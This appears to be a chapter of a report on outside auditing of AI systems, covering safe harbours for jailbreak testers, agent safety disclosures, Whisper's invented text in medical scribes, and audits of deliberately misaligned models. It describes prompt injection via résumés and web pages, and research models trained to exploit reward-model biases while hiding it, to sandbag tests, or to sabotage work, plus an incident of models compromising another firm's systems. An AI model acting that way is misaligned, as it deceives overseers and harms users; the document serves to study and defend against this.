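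Companies may also withhold the text in which a model reasons before it answers. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it showed users a model-written summary instead of the original text, citing competitive advantage as one reason. If the hiring model reasoned that a two-year gap in a woman's résumé probably meant maternity leave, the summary might contain only the phrase "considered continuity of employment". The auditor could still detect the unequal scores but would lose a useful clue to their cause. With an open-weight model, the auditor can read all the reasoning, although a model's written reasoning does not always accurately describe how it reached its answer.

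### Terms of use and suspended accounts

An auditor testing whether a model's safeguards work has to try to defeat them, often by "jailbreaking", or wording a request so that the model gives an answer it should refuse. Kiến Thức's *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản* lists jailbreaking among the activities that can put a ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude account at risk.

The Vietnamese outlet also reports that a security researcher known as log4j said OpenAI had disabled their account for "Cyber Abuse". The researcher had written about gaining control of a Samsung television to find out what data it collected, but denied using OpenAI's products to find or exploit weaknesses. OpenAI had not confirmed the reason for the ban. If the researcher is right, people can lose access over legitimate work even when they aren't studying the company's own model.

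An auditor who loses an account partway through a test can't run the remaining comparisons and may also lose the saved conversations. Fear of losing the account or being sued may discourage auditors from starting. The risk is much greater for tests of dangerous abilities than for the hiring audit, whose questions look like ordinary business use.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two voluntary commitments to people who test their models, including by red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). A company offering a legal safe harbour would promise not to take legal action against people who test its models in good faith and in the public interest, provided they follow established practices for reporting security flaws. A company offering a technical safe harbour would promise not to close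 their accounts for this testing.

The proposal's most important condition is that the company should not decide alone who acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic had reserved that decision for themselves in their existing policies, so auditors depended on the judgement of the company they were examining.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea by recommending a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept reports of many kinds of flaws and include legal safe harbours, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. The shared system would matter for the hiring assistant, because a flaw in the developer's model could affect every firm that has built a product on it.

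### Misuse and vetted access

Companies have a serious reason for caution, because an auditor's request can look exactly like an attacker's. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Report Says Company Blocked Possible Use of AI Model* describes five cases in which Anthropic closed the accounts of users researching dangerous pathogens. Anthropic suspected that they were hiding their location or identity, or had links to a government or military in a country it doesn't serve. But it found no concrete evidence of bad intent and accepted that the work might have been for vaccines or treatments. It also warned that sophisticated users exploit the overlap between harmful and beneficial biology to keep "plausible deniability".

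A company that promised never to close a researcher's account would find such cases harder to handle. But the proposed safe harbours cover only people who follow recognized rules of disclosure, and these users had apparently concealed who they were. A university or non-profit could also confirm that an auditor is genuine, so the company would not have to guess and could not choose its own critics. The model could still refuse particular requests. These measures would probably work better for tests of bias or privacy than for tests involving biology, where one harmful answer could matter a great deal.

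Some companies now offer arrangements narrower than a safe harbour. OpenAI lets security professionals verify their identity to avoid being moved to a weaker model, and it has an invitation-only programme for people who need more access. But members of OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* must still obey its usage policies and terms, so admission alone does not protect them as a safe harbour would.

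Anthropic's revised usage policy, in force since 12 November 2026, bans sustained and needless cruelty towards its models but exempts "model testing and research" from that rule alone (Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*). The transparency index has indicators on versions and safe harbours, and it also gave OpenAI, but not Anthropic, a point for describing a scheme that rewards people for reporting flaws in its AI (Wan and colleagues).

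Governments had done little to secure access for outside researchers when Mozilla Foundation's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* reviewed their policies. It found that the EU's AI Act required developers to test their models but set no minimum conditions for such access, while the UK and the US had only non-binding proposals.

Vetted access also changes what an auditor can learn. The company knows who the auditor is and can treat them differently, a risk that using an ordinary account reduces. It may also provide a different model. OpenAI offers GPT-5.6-Cyber only through Daybreak, its vetted security programme, and trained it to refuse fewer risky requests (The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday*). An auditor in the programme can study that model's capabilities, but needs an ordinary account to test what the public version refuses.

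## AI agents: what the makers of 30 products disclose

When the hiring assistant works as an AI agent that writes to candidates and books interviews by itself, even a thorough audit of the underlying model leaves out much of what can go wrong.

An agent works in a loop. The model receives a goal and chooses an action, such as looking up a free hour in a calendar. The maker's software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next action. The agent's safety depends partly on what surrounds the model, including this software.

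A recruiter may notice if a chatbot confuses two applicants, but an agent with an email tool that makes the same mistake sends a rejection to the wrong person. Tools also bring in text that strangers wrote. An applicant could hide a line in a résumé telling the agent to rank that résumé first, an attack known as prompt injection. If the agent has a memory, the line might still affect how it scores the next applicant. The firm also decides whether a recruiter must approve each letter, and it might instruct the agent to fill every interview slot by Friday.

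Errors also accumulate over a long task. If a model chooses a wrong action 1 per cent of the time, independently at each step, an agent that takes 20 steps will make at least one mistake in 18 per cent of its tasks (1 − 0.99²⁰). Some of those mistakes will be harmless and the agent will correct others, but an auditor has to run the whole agent to find out how many fall into either group.

### Who knows what about one agent

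HubSpot sells software that companies use to keep track of their customers. HubSpot's *Breeze Agents* lists 14 agents that work inside this software, including one that answers support questions and one that writes to sales prospects. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) used Breeze as a case study in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found that it ran only on OpenAI's models. OpenAI, HubSpot and the company using the agent therefore hold different parts of the information an auditor would want.

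| Company | What it knows | What it probably doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, the model's developer | How it trained and tested the model, and what requests it receives, for as long as it keeps them | What HubSpot's software did with the answers |
| HubSpot, the agent's maker | Which model each agent uses, its built-in instructions, its tools and filters, and the results of HubSpot's own tests | What the model learned from, and what customers do with the output outside HubSpot |
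| The customer, which sets up and uses the agent | Which data and actions it allowed, who approves them, and which of its clients complained | The full built-in instructions, the unpublished test results, and perhaps the model version |

Customers make many of the decisions that affect safety. According to HubSpot's *Run agents using workflows*, they choose which agent to run, what information it receives and what happens to its output. Their administrators switch on access to customer records and files. Some tools can change those records or publish content, and HubSpot says these tools may require manual approval. Staufer and colleagues found that approval was the default, but that automatically triggered agents could run without it. Two customers could therefore run the same agent at very different levels of risk.

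HubSpot chooses the models for its Breeze agents, so a customer that has tested its agent needs to worry about model changes. Digital Applied, an agency that writes about HubSpot, reports that several Breeze agents moved from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 in January 2026, some of them automatically. A test from December would have been weak evidence about how those agents behaved in February. In a presentation about Breeze, HubSpot promises to use the best model for each product, so that customers "don't need to worry about continuity".

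If one of HubSpot's Breeze agents sent one client's contract terms to another, an auditor would want to see what the model had received. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to detect abuse, or longer in some cases. But HubSpot requires its AI providers to keep no data "wherever possible", which protects the clients' privacy. This can also leave HubSpot and its customer as the only companies with a record, and either might be at fault.

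### How the index chose and described the agents

Staufer and colleagues published their survey in February 2026 and revised it in May. They used AI research tools to find 95 candidates, checked the list against other catalogues and consulted two experts on Chinese products. To be included, an agent had to make at least three tool calls by itself, be able to change something outside the conversation, and handle different kinds of loosely specified tasks. It also needed a sign of importance, such as 10,000 internet searches or a maker worth at least $1 billion, and had to be a public, general-purpose product that someone without engineering skills could use.

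Thirty agents qualified by the cutoff of 31 December 2025. Twelve, including ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's Claude Code, work mainly through chat. Five operate a browser or a whole device. The other 13, including Breeze and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, are tools that businesses use to automate their work.

The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in all, on subjects from price and legal ownership to memory, stop buttons and safety tests. A second researcher reviewed every entry, and the team discussed the 37 they disagreed on. They used public documents and, where possible, explored the products themselves, but they ran no experiments.

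The researchers sent each company its draft entries on 12 December and asked for corrections by 11 January. Only 23 per cent replied, and the companies behind just four agents made substantive comments. The holidays may have contributed to the low response. With so few replies, the survey may have missed some public information, since companies' replies filled gaps in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index.

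### Features and safety

Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. Of the 240 fields on safety, evaluation and impact, 135 (56 per cent) were empty, compared with about 8 per cent of the rest. An auditor can easily learn what an agent costs, what it connects to and what its maker advertises it for, but will often find nothing about how it behaved in a safety test.

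| What is publicly documented | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A scheme for reporting security flaws | 18 |
| A general AI safety framework | 15 |
| Results of capability benchmarks | 9 |
| An isolated environment for the agent to run in | 9 |
| Results of internal safety tests | 5 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Safety testing by outsiders | 3 |

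The makers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no internal safety results. The researchers found no information about outside testing for 23 of the 30. They named only Claude, ChatGPT and Codex as having documented outside tests, and did not explain how they classed the remaining four. HubSpot's Breeze may be one of those four, because the researchers report that the firm PacketLabs tried to break into it but HubSpot published neither the method nor the results.

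The disclosure gap is most worrying for agents that act with little supervision. Staufer and colleagues rated autonomy from level 1, where the user directs every step, to level 5, where the user can only watch. Chat agents mostly work at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at 4 or 5, while business agents can reach level 5 once deployed. AI Agent Index's *Further Details* reports that only four of the 13 agents at the highest levels of autonomy have any published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

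In the revised figures, 66 per cent of the safety fields were empty for business agents, 60 per cent for browser agents and 44 per cent for chat agents. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* uses older figures and ranks browser agents worst, at 64 per cent, with business agents at 63. The labels seem to have been swapped, because the 64 per cent comes from 67 of 104 fields, and five browser agents with eight safety fields each have only 40 fields between them. Either way, the gap between browser and business agents is too small to mean much.

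Not every empty safety field is a failure by the maker. One of the eight fields is for known incidents, and an agent may not have had any. Another is for capability benchmarks, which aren't really about safety. But even without those two, at least 89 of the 180 fields across the 30 products are empty.

The count of four system cards is also generous. The paper counts ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, but elsewhere it says that only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use have a dedicated card. For Claude Code's safety tests, it cites Anthropic's system card for a model, Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use is not on the AI Agent Index website's list of 30 products.

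Ten of the 30 agents show a detailed record of their actions and reasoning while they work, and six show a summary. Four had no documented way to stop them, including one from IBM, the company with the highest score for disclosure about its model. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its web requests cryptographically, which lets a website confirm who sent them. Six others identify themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser, so an auditor comparing an agent's log with a website's records would struggle to tell the agent's visits from a person's.

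The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), had already found plenty of information about what agents could do but little about their safety. It covered 67 agents under looser criteria, and the later edition kept only nine of its fields unchanged, so comparing the two can't show whether disclosure has improved.

### The case for relying on the model's documents

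Many makers answer safety questions by pointing to the underlying model, according to Leon Staufer, who led the 2025 edition of the survey. Outside China, almost all the agents in the survey run on models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, which have far more safety staff than a typical agent company. The makers therefore have a reasonable case, since it would be wasteful for each of them to repeat those companies' tests. Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI agents* (2026) reports Staufer's view that testing an agent in its context is very hard, and that only the biggest AI companies do it.

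HubSpot could add that it cannot test every combination of data, tools and triggers its customers might choose. It also keeps Breeze mostly inside a company's own databases and tools, which limits the damage an agent can do elsewhere.

These arguments justify relying on the developer for facts about the model, such as which requests it refuses. They don't apply to faults that arise from combining the model with a product. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that can read web pages and act in accounts where the user is already logged in. Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to test it before launch. In April 2025, the firm showed that a malicious web page could make the assistant leak a user's private email (*Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, 2026). A model's developer can measure how often the model obeys instructions planted in a page, but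 not what Comet lets the model access when it obeys them.

Ordinary performance also depends on the whole product. G2's *HubSpot Breeze Customer Agent* reports that HubSpot's support agent passed 18.5 of 50 tasks on average and scored 69 per cent for following policy. G2 is a commercial review site, and one can't tell from its scores whether the model, HubSpot's instructions or G2's own set-up caused the failures. Still, a buyer could not have worked out these results from OpenAI's system card.

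The makers' case is strongest when one company builds both the model and the agent. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5 has a section on the misuse of agents and reports results from a Gray Swan test of attacks on models that use tools. But Claude Code has its own permission rules and can run on any Claude model, so an auditor would need to know which combination of model and rules Anthropic tested.

Business agents often come with security certificates such as SOC 2, which covers how a company protects data. An auditor can use one as evidence that HubSpot protects its servers, but not that a HubSpot Breeze agent will refuse a planted instruction. HubSpot could publish tests of each agent with its default tools and permissions and leave customers to test their own changes, which would take far less work than testing every configuration.

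### What an empty field can hide

The researchers recorded "None found" in the survey when they found no public information, and "None" only when they could confirm that something did not exist. They found no outside testing of Comet, but one day after the paper came out, Trail of Bits published an account of a test it had carried out ten months earlier.

Comet had been tested even though the field was empty, but a user in 2025 could not have known about the test or what it found. Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, says the company closed the gaps before launch. Staufer and colleagues report that other researchers then found several prompt-injection flaws in Comet during 2025. Without the original test report, outsiders couldn't check whether Perplexity already knew about any of these flaws.

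Completed entries also have limits. They average 14 words, and the researchers did not check whether safeguards worked as their makers described. The search covered documents in English and Chinese. It found a published safety framework for only one of the five agents from companies incorporated in China, though the researchers note that the others may have unpublished practices. The survey also leaves out agents that companies use only internally and products built for one field, so the hiring assistant would not have qualified.

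### Agents in late 2026

No newer edition of the survey seems to have appeared by early December 2026, but some commercial ratings have. One of them, Adversa AI's *HubSpot Breeze Agent Security Risks*, scores an agent's exposure to attack partly from its maker's documents. According to Adversa AI, HubSpot's model card lists prompt injection as a subject of its adversarial testing. Adversa AI, a security vendor, has a commercial interest in finding risks, but its rating suggests that HubSpot discloses at least the scope of some tests.

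HubSpot now gives customers "audit cards" that show what its support agent did during a conversation, according to Digital Applied. An outside auditor could ask a customer for the cards without HubSpot's permission, unless the contract forbids it.

There are now far more agents than a team could cover by filling in 45 fields by hand for each one. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, write that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. Meta's Muse, released in September, quickly passed four million users.

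Matias and Zhang call for independent reporting of incidents involving agents, including those built on open models. They note that after OpenAI's models compromised another AI company's systems during a security test in summer 2026, developers found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. Independent reports could reveal failures by agents whose makers publish nothing. But investigators would still need the agent's logs to tell whether the model, the maker's software or the customer's settings had caused the failure.

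## A medical transcription tool that deleted the recordings

One widely used tool that writes up medical consultations deleted the audio of what the doctor and patient said. For this kind of tool, that audio is the equivalent of an agent's logs.

Nabla makes an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. It built the scribe on Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. *OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* (Burke and Schellmann, Associated Press, 2024) reported that Whisper sometimes invents whole sentences and that OpenAI warned against using it in "high-risk domains". More than 30,000 clinicians used Nabla's tool, which had transcribed an estimated 7 million visits. Nobody could check those transcripts against the conversations, because the tool erased the audio for what Nabla's chief technology officer, Martin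 Raison, called "data safety reasons".

An auditor would want four records of each visit: the recording, the transcript, the draft note and the note the doctor signed. Comparing the two notes shows what the doctor corrected, and comparing the draft with the transcript shows what the software added or left out in its summary. But the auditor needs the recording to check whether anyone said what is in the transcript.

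### How often Whisper invented text

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often Whisper invents text. (Schellmann worked on both this study and the Associated Press report.) The researchers used AphasiaBank, an archive of interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group of people without it. The archive includes human transcripts, so the researchers knew what each person had said. They cut the interviews of 437 people into 13,140 clips, which were about a sentence long and lasted 10 seconds on average.

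The researchers ran every clip through Whisper twice in spring 2023, because invented text tends to change between runs. When one speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter", Whisper added a sentence about softened butter the first time and one about egg wash the second. The researchers picked out clips whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than the human transcript, then checked them by hand. This method misses invented text that was identical in both runs, so their count is probably too low.

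They found invented text for 187 clips, or 1.4 per cent. Over the two runs, those clips produced 312 faulty transcripts, about 1.2 per cent of all transcripts. The researchers judged 38 per cent of the faulty transcripts harmful: 19 per cent contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, 13 per cent had false names, relationships or health conditions, and 8 per cent had phrases such as "Thank you for watching!" or made-up web addresses. A doctor would delete a stray "thank you for watching", but might not notice a plausible health condition that the patient never mentioned.

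Whisper invented text for 1.7 per cent of clips from speakers with aphasia and 1.2 per cent of those from the control group. The gap was statistically significant and remained when the researchers compared speakers of similar age, education and other characteristics. Pauses seem to explain much of the gap. On average, 41 per cent of a clip from a speaker with aphasia contained no detectable speech, compared with 15 per cent for the control group. Once the researchers allowed for pauses and the number of words, aphasia no longer had a significant effect at the usual 5 per cent level. A clinic that treats many stroke patients could therefore get a higher share of faulty transcripts than average.

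Speech services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies invented nothing comparable on the same 187 clips. But the researchers had selected those clips because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison favours the other services. Whisper had also improved by December 2023, when it invented text for only 12 of the 187 clips.

*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Barański and colleagues that a later version, large-v3, still produced text for 40.3 per cent of clips containing no speech. Consultations have silent stretches too, for instance while a doctor listens to a patient's chest. Developers have also trained other speech models on Whisper's output, so the defect isn't confined to Whisper, according to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026).

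Anyone can download Whisper's weights, but Koenecke and colleagues used its API and mainly needed recordings with reliable transcripts. Open weights matter more for repairing the model. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) describes an adapted version of Whisper that produced no harmful made-up text on the AphasiaBank recordings Koenecke and colleagues had identified, though it got stuck repeating words on 10 of them.

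Nabla's own model was closed. With a clinic's help, an auditor could have tested the tool on staged consultations, but could not have checked its transcripts of the millions of past visits.

### Faulty notes in one clinic

Suppose a clinic has 20,000 visits a year, each lasting 15 minutes. The 1.2 per cent rate is for clips of about 10 seconds, and a 15-minute visit contains 90 of those. If each clip independently has a probability *p* of producing invented text, the chance that a visit's transcript contains any is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁹⁰. With *p* at 1.2 per cent, this is 66 per cent, or about 13,300 visits a year, compared with 240 if the rate applied to whole visits.

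That result is for Whisper as it was in spring 2023. Nabla's model may be far better, so the table also includes rates 10 and 100 times lower. The table assumes that all the invented text reaches the draft note and that doctors correct nine out of ten faulty drafts.

| Rate per 10-second clip | Faulty drafts a year | Notes still faulty after review |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 13,300 | 1,330 |
| 0.12% | 2,050 | 205 |
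| 0.012% | 215 | 21 |

If the study's 38 per cent held, about eight of the 21 remaining notes would contain harmful text even at the lowest rate. Invented text probably clusters in visits with long silences, so fewer notes would be faulty overall, but certain patients would have more of them. Without recordings, neither the clinic nor an auditor can tell which row is most accurate.

### Nabla's reply

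Two days after the Associated Press report, Nabla (2024) replied that storing full recordings by default "would raise more ethics and privacy problems than it would solve". It said it based this view on feedback from clinicians. Doctors could store the audio of a particular visit if their employer allowed it and the patient agreed. Some recordings may therefore survive, but visits that doctors choose one at a time are unlikely to be a representative sample.

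Nabla also described its safeguards. It had trained its own model, based on Whisper, on 7,000 hours of hand-annotated medical conversations. Its software splits each draft note into separate facts, and a language model checks them against the transcript and other patient information. Professional medical scribes evaluate each new version, and the product reminds doctors to review the note, which they usually do soon after the visit.

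The automatic check can catch errors the software makes when summarizing the transcript. But if the transcript itself contains an invented sentence, the check may treat that sentence as proof. The doctor then has to notice the error from memory. *For the record*, a review of research on these tools, warns that AI drafts read fluently but can contain errors serious enough to change a patient's care.

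Nabla said it had processed 9 million visits and that hallucination had "never been reported as a significant issue". But doctors can report only the errors they notice. Nabla also advertised in a store listing that users edited just 5 per cent of its notes on average. That could mean the notes were very accurate or that busy doctors signed them without reading closely, and an auditor would need the recordings to find out which.

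In a second post, Nabla reported running its model on the study's 187 clips and finding no invented text. *CrisperWhisper* makes this result believable, but the test shows little about the product. By December 2023, Whisper itself no longer invented text on 175 of those clips, and they are single sentences from interviews rather than whole consultations. Even if the clips had been a random sample, finding no invented text in 187 of them would be consistent with a true rate as high as 1.6 per cent of clips.

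### Between keeping everything and keeping nothing

A company can't leak or misuse a recording it has deleted, and patients have reason to worry about leaks and misuse. National Law Review's *The Doctor Is In … and So Is the AI* describes a lawsuit filed in November 2026 against Dayton Children's Hospital. The suit alleges that an AI company kept recordings or transcripts of children's visits and used data from the visits to improve its commercial models. Hughes's *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use* reports an earlier suit by California patients who say two health systems recorded them without consent.

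Retention periods for recordings vary widely between companies. According to its *What is Data Storage in Healthcare?*, Heidi never keeps the audio. Medscape's *How do I delete a recording in Scribe* gives a limit of 72 hours, and Commure's *Data retention policy* gives a limit of six years. Jane, which sells software to clinics, lets each clinic choose.

A clinic could keep recordings for a month, let an outside auditor compare some of them with the notes, and then delete them all. It would lose the evidence for later disputes unless it paused deletion whenever a patient questioned a note.

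Alternatively, the clinic could ask patients for permission to keep a small random sample of recordings for longer. At the lowest rate in the table, about 280 recordings out of 20,000 would give an auditor a 95 per cent chance of having at least one faulty draft to examine. Measuring the rate precisely would take more recordings. The clinic should choose the visits before anyone has seen the notes, and the auditor should check who refused. Patients with aphasia may find it harder to give consent, and leaving them out would make the scribe look better than it is. ArcaMax reports that UC San Diego Health, which uses Nabla, already asks for written consent every year and spoken consent at each visit. It could add a question about audit samples fairly easily.

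Patients could check their notes against the audio if they had it. But UCSF Health does not count its scribe's recordings as part of the medical record, does not give patients copies, and generally forbids them to make their own recordings. The American Medical Association's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports that a Washington state judge ruled against patient access in 2026, treating exam-room audio as similar to handwritten notes.

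Patients in England have more rights. Under NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, they can request any audio that still exists, and the health organization should pause deletion when they do. Otherwise, it may delete the recording and transcript once a professional has approved the summary, unless it needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. The June 2026 version of the guidance keeps this rule. A hospital can therefore keep recordings for an audit but isn't required to.

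### How health systems and researchers test scribes

When Ontario's procurement agency chose which AI scribes to approve for the province's health workers, it had recordings to test them against. It gave every supplier the same two simulated consultations, and medical professionals judged the resulting notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reviewed their comments on the 20 suppliers that won approval. Twelve suppliers' scribes recorded the wrong drug. Nine made things up, such as a blood test that nobody had mentioned. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes. Two recordings are too few to estimate an error rate per visit, but so many errors in such a small test are worrying.

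The agency approved these suppliers partly because accuracy counted for only 4 per cent of the score, while a presence in Ontario counted for 30 per cent. A supplier could score zero for accuracy and still pass. Suppliers also produced the notes without evaluators watching. They signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but they could have processed a recording several times and submitted the best result, much as companies could on LMArena. The Auditor General of Ontario recommended live demonstrations. Participants in a C.D. Howe Institute (2026) discussion noted that the findings apply to tools in use through summer 2025, and that the tools change quickly enough to need regular retesting.

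The Auditor General of Ontario cited the UK as a good example because NHS England had told health organizations in April 2025 to use only scribes registered as Class I medical devices. In July 2026, however, National Health Executive reported that the UK's medical device regulator did not class tools as medical devices if they only transcribe, summarize or draft text for a clinician to review. According to NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, health organizations are still responsible for using such tools safely. Suppliers can certify themselves for a national register, but NHS England makes only preliminary checks that their applications are complete and does not endorse them.

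*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) tested Nabla's scribe with real patients by randomly assigning 238 doctors to use Nabla, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or no scribe for two months from November 2024. Nabla reduced the time doctors spent writing notes by 9.5 per cent compared with the control group, while DAX made no significant difference. Doctors reported that both scribes "occasionally" made clinically significant errors. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* says that omissions and wrong pronouns were the most common. The accuracy findings come from surveys of the doctors, so they can't include errors the doctors missed.

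Other studies have the same limitation. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 doctors rated 356 of the 7,545 notes that an AI scribe had helped write. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* had clinicians audit their own notes and says proprietary algorithms make independent validation difficult. Recordings would remove much of that difficulty, because an auditor can compare a note with the recording without knowing how the software works.

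Doctors also make mistakes in their notes, and nobody expects them to record every visit as proof. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared assessors' scores for 18 pairs of notes, each with one by a clinician and one by an AI scribe. The AI notes scored higher overall, at 37.1 out of 40 against 34.6, mainly because they were more thorough and better organized. The clinicians' notes scored slightly higher for accuracy, at 4.83 out of 5 against 4.67, but the sample is too small to settle which kind is more accurate.

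There is still a reason to keep more evidence about AI scribes. A faulty update could put the same kind of error into thousands of doctors' notes at once, and each doctor would see only a few of the errors.

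## An experiment that gave auditors different levels of access

An auditor with a recording of a medical visit can check the AI scribe's note for errors without access to its model. Other faults, such as an aim that a model pursues but does not reveal, are much harder to find from outside. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams of researchers to investigate it.

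The aim was to exploit mistakes made by reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to give answers people like. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic trained the model to do this in two stages. In the first stage, the training text included invented documents about a fictional Oxford research paper. This paper listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. In the second stage, Anthropic trained the model to act on 47 of these biases while concealing that it was doing so.

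VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that the teams did not know the aim, and that three of them received the model's weights and samples of its training data. Those three found the aim, but the fourth team, which had only API access, did not.

The teams' methods included behavioural tests, tools for interpreting the model's internals, and analysis of the training data. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, success relied heavily on the data samples. The invented documents explained the biases in plain English, so a team without them might have noticed the chocolate and the missing medical advice but would have had to guess what connected the two.

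### What four teams can establish

The experiment shows that auditors with enough access can find a concealed aim without knowing in advance what it is. It is much weaker evidence that API access is not enough. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail anyway, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the API team. Anthropic also did not assign access at random, so the API team may have differed from the others in skill or choice of methods.

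The three successful teams had both weights and training data, so their success can't show whether either one alone would have been enough. An auditor of the hiring assistant would need to know this, because a developer might agree to share only one.

Anthropic's method of planting the flaw also left a written explanation of it in the training data. If the hiring model had learned a bias from thousands of old hiring decisions, no document in the data would describe it, and searching the data would be less useful. The teams examined only one model, which did have a hidden aim, so the experiment could not measure how often auditors raise false alarms about harmless models.

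### AI agents repeat the audit

People can't repeat this kind of audit once they know the answer, but an AI agent can start fresh each time. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that a single agent with chat, data-search and interpretability tools found the aim in 13 per cent of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their first idea. When Anthropic ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Anthropic had developed the agents on the same audit, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

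The agents relied on searching the training data and on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that people can label. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the model's own training data, but failed with one trained on text without the Oxford documents. The autoencoder may therefore have worked partly as another way to search the training data, even though it seemed to reveal the model's internals.

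Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then found a method that did not need the training data. Without that data, earlier tools had not reliably led agents to the model's aim. The researchers trained one copy of the model to describe its activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. In a typical successful audit, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read a description of the activations that mentioned known reward-model biases.

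The new method has limits. It worked on activations from just before the middle of the model, but descriptions from a later layer did not mention reward models. It also didn't help agents find many more of the individual biases. The researchers had extended the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which was reasonable but favoured their own tool.

Automated agents have therefore narrowed the gap between auditors who have the training data and auditors who have only the weights. But the method requires copying and retraining the whole model, so it doesn't help auditors who have only API access.

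### Blind audits that include harmless models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) also tested for false alarms. A team led by the UK AI Security Institute prepared two models that sandbagged, meaning they hid their abilities during tests, and three harmless ones. It gave some of them distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The auditors had the weights and 160 person-hours. They read transcripts, tried different prompts, and used simple classifiers called probes to look for signs of deception in the activations.

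The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. Someone tossing a coin for each model would do that badly or worse about 19 per cent of the time. The auditors were suspicious of all three harmless models, and the only model they were confident in releasing was a sandbagger. Relying on the probes would have led to somewhat better answers, but the probes had also produced false alarms, and the auditors didn't trust them enough.

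In a second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. They now recognized the sandbagging model they had wanted to release and cleared one harmless model, but became unsure about the other sandbagging model, so they got two of the five right. Later analysis showed that training the sandbagging models on a single correct answer from a test restored their full performance on that test, but the auditors had run out of time to try this on every test. The training also raised some harmless models' scores, so it is better at removing sandbagging than at proving that a model was sandbagging.

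Fine-tuning may still be one of the most useful kinds of access to request. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) found that a small, fixed set of training examples could expose hidden behaviours even when the auditor didn't know what triggered them. Its method has not yet been compared with others.

Black-box testing did better in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic trained three models to sabotage the company's own work, but not to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless models. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations with the five models. A researcher then had two hours to review the results and classified all five correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right about 3 per cent of the time.

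The agent's reports and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but it lost that evidence when it summarized thousands of conversations. The human auditor found the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

An outside auditor might find this kind of test harder to reproduce. The models sabotaged Anthropic's internal work and some other coding tasks but mostly behaved normally elsewhere, so the test conversations had to resemble those tasks. An auditor who could only query the models would still have needed to know how Anthropic used them.

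### Results in favour of black-box methods

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared 13 sets of auditing tools, some black-box and some white-box. They made 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained each model not to admit to its behaviour. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make up to ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

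| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a helper that gets the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that gives the model plain text to continue | 58.0% |
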